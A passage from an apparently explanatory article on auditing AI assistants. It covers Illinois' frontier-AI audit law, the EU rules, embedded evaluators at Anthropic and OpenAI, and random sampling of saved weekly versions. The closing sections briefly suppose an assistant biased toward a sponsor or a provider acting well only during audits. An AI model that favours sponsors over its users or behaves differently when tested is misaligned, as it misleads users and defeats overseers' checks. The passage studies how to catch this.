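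The European rule also wouldn't normally cover her assistant, because it applies to high-risk systems, such as software that evaluates job candidates, and ordinary shopping isn't on the list. The duties don't apply yet either. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

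Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law requires developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party to audit them every year. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

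The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that large developers must publish and implement a safety framework. Like Anthropic's risk ratings, a good audit result wouldn't show that an assistant is loyal to its users.

According to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026), the bill that legislators passed in May requires developers to submit a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Modifying a model does not trigger an extra audit. A new memory file or a changed list of shops would probably not require a report, since neither changes the model.

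California and New York also regulate the largest developers, but Latham & Watkins find no equivalent of the Illinois audit in either state's law. A separate California bill, AB 1405, proposed in 2025 that AI auditors enrol in a public register. A register could help people see who audited a system and complain about bad auditors, but it wouldn't cause anyone to carry out an audit.

### Evaluators inside the companies

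Evaluators who work inside a company might not have to wait for a trigger. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Anthropic says they will have access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. This is far more access than outside researchers had when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and it could let the evaluators see what the training rewards.

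The first evaluator at Anthropic will be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic will pay Faculty for its work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profit organisations that would use their own money.

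Anthropic and OpenAI have also been negotiating with evaluators over what the evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, 2026. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

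OpenAI was still finalising contracts with assessors in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI had also just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who fear for their jobs may tell an embedded evaluator less.

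The commitments are voluntary. Six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September. It includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but each company can still decide how much to show the auditor.

### Auditing a system that changes every week

An annual audit of an assistant that changes every week may test only one of about 52 versions. If an update introduced a fault at a random time of year, and the next audit was certain to find it, the fault would still affect users for six months on average. The audit could also give users unjustified confidence in later versions.

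Even the version that passed may behave differently in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The bookkeeper's assistant is a whole system, and Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as testers move from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together.

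The best reason to audit anyway is that some important things change slowly. A provider may update its assistant every week but keep the same business model, training rewards and release procedure for years. An auditor who finds that the provider trains it on completed purchases, or never tests updates for the effect of commissions, has learned something about all of a year's 52 versions.

An auditor can also look back at earlier versions if the provider has to keep them. If five of the 52 versions were biased towards a sponsor, an auditor who picked ten at random would have about a 67% chance of picking at least one biased version. If only one was biased, the chance would be 19%. The provider wouldn't know in advance which weeks the auditor would choose, so it couldn't behave well only for the audit. The saved versions would need to include the hidden instructions and tools. Users' notes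 could be included only if the users consented.

The medical rules combine checks at every update with oversight of the manufacturer. The manufacturer runs the agreed test each time it changes the device. The FDA can refuse to authorise a plan for some high-risk devices if the company's procedures for making and controlling them don't meet the agency's standards. A provider could likewise run the same price, commission and privacy tests on each weekly update, and an auditor could rerun some of them each year on saved versions to check the recorded results.
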